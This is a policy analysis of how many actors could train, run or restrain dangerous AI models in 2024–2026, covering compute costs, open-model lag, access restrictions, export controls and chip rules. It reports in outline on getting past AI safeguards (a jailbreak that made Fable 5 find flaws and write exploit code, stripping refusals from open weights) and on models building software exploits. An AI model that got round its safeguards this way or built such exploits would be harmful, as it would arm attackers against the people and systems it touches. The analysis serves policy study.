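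The claim that only a few projects could train a dangerous model was true until early 2024 if GPT-4's level of capability, or a lower one, counts as dangerous. It was still defensible at the end of that year, when there were nine such developers and a regulator could have visited them all, but it was false by 2026. If Nathan Lambert was right that, within months of Claude Mythos's announcement, Z.ai passed the level of capability that had made Mythos alarming, the claim became false faster for that higher level.

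In the strategies meant mainly to prevent takeover or a decisive strategic advantage, the danger level is higher still. No developer is known to have reached it, so the training claim remains open for these strategies. If the first such system costs $10 billion to train and that cost falls by a factor of 3 each year, a developer with $1 billion could afford to match it after about two years, and one with $10 million after a little over six. If the cost falls by a factor of 10 each year, they would need one year and three years.

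On those figures, the training claim would probably hold for a year or so after the first dangerous system, but relying on it for a decade would be unwise. Both rates come from a period when people did most of the research. If the first dangerous system were very good at finding cheaper training methods, and those methods leaked, other developers could match it much sooner. But if governments kept most developers from getting large numbers of chips, lower prices would help only the developers who could still get them.

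## How many actors could run or release a dangerous model

People who could never afford to train a dangerous model may still be able to use one. How many can do so depends on what kind of access they have and how many copies of the model they would need to run to cause the harm.

### Four kinds of access

Most people use a leading model through its developer's service, where the developer can monitor or refuse requests, ban users or withdraw the model. Having an account therefore doesn't necessarily give someone access to the model's most dangerous abilities. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added classifiers, separate AI systems that detect requests about cyberattacks, biology, chemistry or distillation and pass them to a weaker model. Outsiders spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method of getting round the safeguards on almost any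 request, and found none. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) made some progress towards one in a brief test.

Anyone who runs published weights can avoid such controls. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that this Chinese open model refused most openly malicious requests. But it never refused in ten tasks that involved building an exploit, a program that uses a software flaw to attack a system. Users who run the model themselves can also remove its tendency to refuse.

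Many users of open models rent access from a hosting company instead of running the models themselves. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that one such company, Fireworks, processes over 40 trillion tokens a day. A host can monitor its customers much as a developer can, but a criminal can switch to a host that monitors less, or rent machines and run the model on them.

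Anyone who steals a closed model's weights has the same freedom, and doesn't have to wait for an open model to catch up. Nobody knows how many such thieves there are. The lack of a confirmed public case is only weak evidence that there are none, because thieves and victims both have reasons to keep quiet.

Running many copies of a model at once requires a lot of computing power as well as access to the model. The need for computing power matters for some harms and hardly at all for others.

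### Harms that need one copy and harms that need thousands

Breaking into a computer can take very little computing power. Programmers often publish the repair for a browser flaw before users receive the update, and an attacker can study the repair to find the flaw. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) had the open model GLM-5.3 do this for Firefox, and it built working exploits for six releases at roughly $1,000 each. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the closed model Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for a known flaw in the core of Windows.

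By contrast, it would take many copies working for a long time to fill social media with propaganda for a year, attack thousands of organisations at once or replace a laboratory's whole research staff. Replacing the research staff matters most for the strategies concerned with a decisive strategic advantage, because a developer could use the extra researchers to build a still more powerful system.

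### What it cost to run a model like GPT-3

Ben Cottier's study for Rethink Priorities includes early estimates of what different uses of a language model would cost. Cottier based most of them on BLOOM, the open model of GPT-3's size, and gave 90 per cent intervals for the larger ones:

| Use | Cost of compute | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| Run one copy for a day, producing 150 million words | $240 | One excellent computer science graduate for three months |
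| Buy the same number of words through OpenAI's service | $4,000 | Almost none |
| Write as much as 1% of all tweets for a year | $160,000 ($88,000–260,000) | 10 developers and engineers |
| Make a million programmers 1–10% more productive | $2 million ($260,000–8.4 million) | 20 developers and engineers |
| Largest deployment Cottier considered viable | $2.6 million ($950,000–6.2 million) | No estimate |

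Cottier estimated that the largest viable deployment would cost 20 per cent as much as developing such a model, with an interval of 10 to 68 per cent. The percentage depends heavily on whose development costs are used. By his estimates, the deployment cost of $2.6 million is about 5 per cent of what OpenAI spent on compute for GPT-3 and 43 per cent of what Meta spent on replicating it.

He also thought that hundreds to thousands of people had the skill and money to run a GPT-3-like model on their own in 2022. As far as he could tell, only well-funded companies and their partners had trained one by then. The deployment claim was therefore already false for that level of capability, though the training claim was still true. This mattered little at the time because GPT-3 was not very dangerous.

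Cottier concluded that people who want to limit the spread of AI should concentrate on development. Development takes more computing power and expertise than deployment, which gives a regulator more opportunities to intervene, and the developer of a model is usually the actor best placed to deploy it. Barnett's plan to restrict training before use relies on the same difference in resources.

This is a good argument for acting before a dangerous model exists. It is less helpful afterwards, because a high development cost does not protect anyone from a model whose developer has published the weights. The decision to publish may be a regulator's last chance to deal with one company instead of thousands of users. Cottier's largest deployment also looks small now that Anthropic spends billions of dollars a quarter on computing power, partly to serve customers.

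### How far open models trail closed ones

If the best open model is six months behind the best closed one, a dangerous ability that first appears in a closed model should be available to almost anyone about six months later. Several groups have measured this lag.

Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, measured how far open models trailed the best model in the world from January to late May 2026. For each day, they found the latest date on which the world's best model was not clearly better than that day's best open model. To allow for uncertainty, they recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and counted the open model as having caught up if it won in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. The average lag is four months under this generous rule, and six months if the open model must have the higher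 score.

Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language models, gives more recent figures in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). He found that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on 4 November, matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, released 64 days earlier. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open model had come out. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

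The lag has been somewhat longer in cybersecurity. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on short tasks. It matched a closed model from almost seven months earlier on a simulated company network attack, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours.

| Source | Open model | Ability | Lag |
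|---|---|---|---|
| Edwards and Emberson | Best on each day, January–May 2026 | General | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter rule |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | General | About 6 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, as of October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, as of December 2026 | General | 3 months |

The lag shows no clear trend. AISI had earlier measured a lag of six to ten months in cybersecurity for open models released between January and September 2025, so the cybersecurity lag had narrowed. But the four-month lag that Edwards and Emberson found was slightly longer than the three-month average that Epoch AI had found for January 2023 to October 2025.

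### Why the lag in danger may be different

Open models tend to fall further behind closed ones on private tests, which their developers could not have seen. *How far behind are open models*, which compares results on 17 tests, gives a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show the same pattern. It scored 75 per cent on a public programming test, where OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81, but 42 per cent on a private test written by CAISI, where GPT-5.5 scored 78. Developers of open models may be working harder to improve their scores on the public tests. Most published estimates of the lag also leave out closed models that companies have built but not released, which makes the lag look shorter still.

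Dangerous abilities can also lag behind general ones. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was about three months behind in general capability when its weights came out, but the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a much larger gap in exploit development. Kimi K3 did not reach the most serious result, which lets an attacker run any code on the target, in any of 41 tasks. The leading American models reached it in 20 on average. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason. A developer training on a closed model's answers would have few good examples of exploits if that model refused to write them.

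The same assessment shows how an average can make a model look safer than it is. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in AISI's simulated network attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, but it finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. AISI estimated that an attempt with GLM-5.2 cost $46. If Kimi K3 cost about the same, ten attempts would cost about $460. Repeated attempts against a real company would be harder, because the simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

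UK AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure everything those models could do, but the public gets the versions with safeguards. An open model that is six months behind may therefore be more useful to a criminal planning an attack than a closed model that refuses to help.

Open models' lag behind closed ones also stops mattering for a particular harm once an open model is capable enough to cause that harm. GLM-5.3's exploits worked even though better closed models existed. The lag in general scores is therefore a rough guide to when a dangerous ability will spread, and the actual delay could be several months longer or shorter.

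### The hardware for one copy

In August 2025, Epoch AI found that anyone with a good gaming chip could run a model as capable as the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. Its example was an Nvidia RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500, according to the text reproduced on the Longterm Wiki. Epoch AI warned that the real lag might be somewhat longer, since developers are more likely to tune small models for particular tests.

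That finding concerns models with up to about 40 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The leading open models are far larger. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (Shen, 2026, *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*). At one byte per parameter, its weights take up 2.8 terabytes, which would fill the memory of about 20 Nvidia H200 data-centre chips. At $30,000 each, those chips would cost $600,000.

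Such a model might not even fit in the memory of the largest cluster that Scher and colleagues' treaty would leave unmonitored. That cluster, sixteen H100s, has 1.28 terabytes of memory, and Kimi K3 would need 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte per parameter. The owner could keep some of the weights in slower storage, but the model would then run more slowly.

Few individuals would spend $600,000 on chips, but they can rent the hardware by the hour or pay a host for each token. An attempt at AISI's simulated attack can cost less than $50 this way. Cottier's estimate of hundreds to thousands of people is therefore far too low for today's open models. A limit on owning chips would keep the largest models off private machines, but people could still use them unless hosting companies also checked what their customers were doing.

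### Whether scarce computing power limits serious use

The best argument that the deployment claim will remain true is that the most valuable work now takes a lot of inference. Reasoning models need more of it than older models, and developers increasingly run many agents, which are copies of a model that use tools and work for long periods without supervision. On this view, publishing a model's weights gives most people less capability than the leading companies have, because most people cannot run the model at the same scale.

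OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, is an example of that scale. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) that about 10,000 agents found the solution in 88 hours. One agent would need about 100 years to do the same 880,000 hours of work.

OpenAI's costs are not public, but a rough calculation is possible. Suppose each agent wrote 50 tokens a second without stopping. The total would be

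10,000 × 50 × 88 × 3,600 ≈ 158 billion tokens

This would cost about $8 million at the $50 per million output tokens that Anthropic charged for Fable 5, not counting the text that the agents read. If one chip could produce a total of 500 tokens a second across all the agents it served, the run would need 1,000 chips at once. A group with 16 such chips would need seven and a half months to do the same work.

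A government or a large company could easily pay $8 million, but most criminals and university departments could not. Not everyone with the money can get the chips, either. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes demand for tokens as growing much faster than supply. Anthropic planned to remove Fable 5 from its subscription plans after two weeks and restore it once it had enough capacity.

But scarcity is a weaker barrier for a fixed task than for work at the frontier. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given score falls 5 to 10 times a year, even though the best scores have required increasingly expensive models. At that rate, an $8 million run would cost $80,000 to $320,000 two years later. The run is also small compared with the market, since Fireworks processes about 250 times as many tokens every day.

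Readers of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* argued over how much inference costs matter for dangerous work. One thought researchers should count them because reasoning models have made training compute a poor measure of total cost. But the same reader agreed that tasks AI could already do were so cheap that inference costs would hardly matter if one of those tasks were catastrophic. Scarce computing power therefore offers some protection against harms that require large numbers of agents, but almost none against a Firefox exploit that costs $1,000.

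### How long restricted releases lasted in 2026

Developers can also choose to limit deployment. Anthropic initially judged Mythos-class models too dangerous for general release, according to Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026). It gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations in April and released Fable 5 to everyone two months later.

The restriction lasted longer than those two months, because Fable 5 had safeguards that blocked much of the dangerous work. Anthropic gave a version with fewer safeguards, Claude Mythos 5, only to vetted partners, and it has done the same with later models. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes that model as identical to the public Fable 5.2 underneath, but available only to organisations that pass a verification programme. The arrangement had continued for more than seven months by the end of November,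 apart from a short withdrawal that the American government ordered.

However, the group with access was growing. Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, and later let security teams and biologists apply. OpenAI reserved unrestricted versions of its models with strong cyber abilities for vetted users, according to Axios. Google restricted access for a much shorter time, giving Gemini 4 Argon to partners on 30 September and to the public on 13 October (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

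Restricting a dangerous model protects people only until someone else releases an equally dangerous one without restrictions. In October, GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, compared with 165 for Mythos Preview. By that measure, no open model had matched Mythos Preview six months after its announcement. Lambert thought GLM-5.3 had already passed the level that made Mythos alarming, which could be true even though it scored slightly lower. In general capability, Kimi K3.1 Pro had overtaken Fable 5 by 4 November, less than five months after Fable 5's release. Kimi K3.1 Pro may be weaker at cyber tasks than that suggests, because Kimi K3 did poorly at exploits.

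### The deployment claim for closed and released models

For closed models, the deployment claim was true in a limited form in 2026. Huge numbers of people could use the leading models, but only the developers and probably a few hundred vetted organisations could freely use their most dangerous cyber abilities. Each new level of capability stayed restricted for roughly four to seven months before open models came close. The restriction depends on the safeguards holding and on nobody stealing the weights, and a single theft could end it immediately for the stolen model.

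The claim that only a few actors could run or release a dangerous model is false for released models when one copy is enough to cause the harm. In the autumn of 2026, anyone with about $1,000 and some skill could have used a released model to repeat the Firefox attacks. Whether such a model counts as dangerous depends on what the strategy is meant to prevent. It does if the aim is to prevent cybercrime, but open models had not been shown to be capable of the takeover that worries Yudkowsky.

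The claim is easier to defend for released models if the harm takes thousands of copies. Under the assumptions used for the Navier–Stokes run, 10,000 agents need 1,000 chips, which many companies could rent. Far fewer companies could rent the 10,000 chips needed for 100,000 agents. Most of the hardware is also in one country. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. But new capacity is doubling every nine months and inference is getting cheaper, so each year more actors will be able to run any given number of agents.

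## How far the leading developers have been coordinated or controlled

Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are public, so any restraint has to apply to developers before release or to the companies that supply their chips. The control claim is that a small set of these developers and suppliers could restrain everyone else by agreeing to limits or yielding to pressure. The test is how many of them matter, whether anyone can identify them, and whether they comply. Events since 2024 suggest that compliance is the hardest to obtain.

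### Voluntary promises

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, co-hosted by Britain and South Korea, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, Cohere, Mistral, G42, the Technology Innovation Institute, Naver, Samsung and Zhipu, the Chinese company now called Z.ai. Meta, xAI and Inflection also signed. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

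The companies promised to publish frameworks for measuring the risks of their most advanced models. They also promised not to develop or deploy any model whose risks they could not mitigate, Total Telecom reported. If every leading developer kept the second promise, that would achieve much of what a regulator could hope to achieve.

But the commitments have no legal force. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policies, classes them as a private-sector proposal that nobody has enacted. According to the law firm Freshfields, 27 countries and the European Union, but not China, agreed at the summit to work towards shared risk thresholds. With no shared threshold yet in place, each company could decide for itself whether its model was too dangerous to release.

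The promise to publish the frameworks is the easiest to check. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. This is reasonable compliance with the least demanding part of the agreement, but it does not show that a company would cancel a profitable model. Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to keep Claude Mythos from the public is better evidence, since it cost the company sales. But Anthropic itself decided how much danger justified a delay and how long it would last, and it might have done the same without signing anything.

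Z.ai's conduct shows that the promise rules out little. CAISI found that the safeguards on Z.ai's open model GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive questions about biology than the safeguards on American models did. Z.ai may have judged the remaining risk acceptable, in which case it kept its promise but the promise gave no protection from that model.

In an earlier agreement, made at the Bletchley summit in November 2023, four major developers said they would open their systems to government testers before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not given Britain's testers that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. The agreement covered about as few companies as any strategist could hope for, everybody knew which companies they were, and the testers could easily tell whether they had access.

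Cooperation on testing later improved. The American government and AISI helped test the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 before Anthropic released it in June 2026. There were still only a few leading developers, so their number cannot explain the change. A more likely explanation is that their models had become dangerous enough that both the companies and the governments wanted the tests.

Agreements between named companies also cover a smaller share of the leading developers as new ones catch up. At the end of 2024, six developers were within six months of the leader, and all except DeepSeek had signed the Seoul commitments. In August 2026, five developers were that close, and two of them, Moonshot and Alibaba, were not among the original signatories.

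### The American restrictions of June 2026

Governments can also compel developers. Export controls require a licence to send certain goods or technology abroad, and American law also counts sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department applied such controls to two models Anthropic had released three days earlier, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (the version with fewer safeguards). The law firm Greenberg Traurig called this the first known American use of export controls of its kind.

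The order barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It complied even though it disagreed with the order and thought that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases.

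Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes what led to the order. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards, and in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then trained a classifier that blocked the technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but also caused harmless programming requests to be refused more often.

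The US government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the export controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic it no longer needed a licence. Public access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

During the dispute, the government also asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the American government had asked a company to restrict a model before its release. OpenAI complied on 26 June by giving the model only to a small group of partners and telling the government who they were. OpenAI objected in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) to making such a process the long-term default. It released the model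 to the public on 9 July, after further tests by CAISI.

Whether OpenAI had a real choice is disputed. A White House official told Axios that the government neither requires nor grants permission for releases, and the president's executive order of 2 June rules out mandatory licensing. But Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the action against Anthropic was an implicit threat to every other developer. His explanation is plausible because the request came less than two weeks after the order to Anthropic, but OpenAI also expected cooperation to get its model to the public sooner.

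These episodes are the strongest evidence for the control claim. The government needed to deal with only two companies, both easy to find, and both complied despite their objections. Their models ran on machines they owned or rented, so they could cut off users worldwide within hours. Anthropic also offered lasting concessions, including earlier government access to important new models and computing power for government tests.

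The government's powers over a longer period are less clear. Just Security argues that courts would quickly block a compulsory licensing system for models unless it had a plausible basis in statute. The administration finished a voluntary framework in August but kept the text secret. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) points out that outsiders do not know which models the framework covers.

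### Foreign developers

The June order affected users everywhere but restrained only an American developer. Anthropic found in its tests that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, could identify the same software flaws that Fable 5 had identified in the Amazon report. Anthropic had an interest in showing that its model was no more dangerous than others. But if its tests were sound, the order removed one model that could find these flaws and left Chinese and American alternatives on the market.

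Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, two weeks after Fable 5 returned, and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI tested the model before that deadline, so the American government knew who was about to publish it and when, but had no power to order a delay. TechInformed confirms that Moonshot published the weights, under a licence that lets people modify and redistribute them. The licence requires some companies that sell access to the model to make a separate agreement with Moonshot, but this requirement would not apply to a criminal running the model privately.

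The White House accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's most powerful model through distillation. TechCentral.ie reported that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, also suggested that Moonshot had got round the controls on Nvidia chips, and that the Commerce Department was investigating. The accusation may support later penalties, but it could not retrieve the weights of Moonshot's model. Penalising only Moonshot would also leave other Chinese developers free to distil the same abilities from that model, as CNAS warned in June.

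American companies may oppose broader restrictions. In a statement published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, China's commerce ministry replied that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. It added that nearly 200 American start-ups had urged their government not to cut off Chinese open models. The ministry was defending its own industry, but its point about American demand is serious. The administration supports open-weight models in general, as Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) explains, so it has to find a way to punish Moonshot without depriving American businesses of the models they use.

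Controls on American developers can also become harder to sustain as foreign developers catch up. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that limits on American releases could slow innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models. On general tests, open models have recently trailed closed ones by about three to six months. If a dangerous ability follows the same pattern, an order to an American company would keep that ability scarce for roughly that long.

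### Controls on chips

Chip controls can affect a foreign developer that ignores American orders, because it still needs hardware. In 2017, Bostrom described computing power as fairly widely distributed. The supply of leading AI chips is now very concentrated. Only ASML makes advanced lithography machines, and TSMC dominates fabrication. Chip design is less concentrated, since Google and Amazon design their own chips, but Chinese developers still want Nvidia's most.

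China's own production of AI chips does not come close to replacing imports. American officials estimated that Huawei could make at most about 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025, about 1 per cent of the world's stock of roughly 20 million frontier AI chips. Huawei's chips are also less powerful than the best American ones.

The United States began restricting sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, and Nvidia complied by designing the H800, a weaker version of its H100 chip, for Chinese customers. DeepSeek still trained a strong model on H800s. In written testimony to a House of Representatives committee, Gregory Allen put the cost of the final pre-training run at $5.576 million, at $2 per chip-hour. That implies about 2.8 million chip-hours, which 2,000 chips could supply in two months. Allen stressed that the cost figure leaves out hundreds of earlier experiments and all the later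 training.

Chinese companies could also rent advanced chips in other countries without importing them. In November 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced a rule meant to stop companies from using remote access to avoid the limits on physical shipments (BIS, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies that are based, or whose ultimate parent company is based, in China or another country under an American arms embargo.

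The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's score is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so the limit is equivalent to

12,000,000 / (1,000 × 16) = 750 H100s

At that size, a cluster of chips about as fast as the H800 could repeat DeepSeek's final pre-training run in about five months. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take 750 H100s more than ten years. If the rule works as intended, it will do much more to keep Chinese developers away from the frontier than to stop them from training models at the level DeepSeek had already reached.

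The limit applies to each data centre, or to a group of centres that share work over a network. A customer might therefore rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected operators. That would be awkward for one large training run but adequate for running many copies of a finished model. Enforcement also depends on what the exporter knows about the customer, which gives a Chinese company a reason to use an intermediary to hide its identity.

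The rule took effect on 19 November, but data centres already serving Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence, so it is too early to measure the rule's effects.

Moonshot reportedly forecast that losing overseas chips would stretch its release cycle from six months to a year or more. When it released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, the model matched a closed one that was about two months old. If each new Moonshot model does the same, then just before the next release its best model will be roughly eight months behind closed models on a six-month schedule, and roughly fourteen months behind on a yearly one. The longer gap would help defenders, though another Chinese developer might close it with its own release.

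Smuggling makes chip controls less effective, but its scale is hard to establish. The rule added licence requirements for advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because American officials feared that buyers there would divert them. PBS News reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate on 3 December that he now believes people are smuggling computers containing the company's chips. His admission is more credible because Nvidia has a commercial interest in playing the problem down, but it does not show how many chips reached China or whether Moonshot used any of them.

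Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million chips are unaccounted for. This estimate is also inconclusive, because missing records do not prove smuggling. But if only 1% of those chips reached a single secret project, the project would have 10,000 of them, more than 13 times the new limit on remote access.

The United States has also used its power over chips inconsistently. The Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing system in January 2025, and four months later the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the system. The November rule formally abolished most of it, including an export classification for the weights of AI models. Four years passed between the first major restrictions and the rule on remote access, and Chinese developers trained several generations of models in that time. Those developers might have had less computing power if the United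 States had acted sooner, even with the same suppliers.

### China's power over its own developers

China's government could restrain Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek much more directly than the American government can. In October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne, the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or research papers, and open-source exports would go through a simpler licensing process.

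Because of the exemption, the controls can stop a dangerous open model from spreading only if officials act before its developer publishes the weights. The draft would let them do this, but it isn't evidence that they would. The commerce ministry listed preventing misuse among its aims, but said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable. ChinaTalk reported that exporters must register the listed technologies in advance until the final rules take effect.

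The proposal could also make international coordination harder. A government that regards advanced AI as a strategic export may be willing to restrict it but still refuse to let foreign inspectors see it. The American chip rule has a similar national purpose. Both governments were gaining more control over AI in late 2026, but each was using that control mainly to protect its own position.

### The control claim in late 2026

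The three questions have different answers for different groups:

| Actors | Few? | Identifiable? | Compliance by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading American developers | Yes | Yes | Anthropic obeyed an order for 18 days, and OpenAI a request for 13 |
| Leading Chinese developers | Yes | Yes | No American power to stop releases; Chinese export controls still in draft |
| Main chip suppliers | Yes | Yes | Nvidia adapted its products to the American rules |
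| Owners and renters of chips | No | Mostly | Uncertain, with the rule on remote access only weeks old |
| People running published weights | No | Rarely | Nobody could make them all stop |

In 2024, a few leading companies agreed on safety promises, but having few signatories did not make the promises effective. In June and July 2026, the US government was able to delay or withdraw American companies' best models for two or three weeks. It did not try to restrict them for longer. It might have succeeded, but it would have faced growing pressure from courts, customers and foreign competitors.

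Control over chips has lasted longer, though it is incomplete. Since 2022, the United States has made computing power more expensive and harder for Chinese developers to get, but they have still trained models that came within months of the best American models.

The control claim is more plausible if the small set is two governments rather than a few companies. In August 2026, every developer within 18 months of the leader was American or Chinese. That fits Scher and colleagues' estimate that a joint halt would give the two countries a couple of years. But in December 2026 the two governments had no agreement to halt, and they were still arguing over whose companies had copied whose models.
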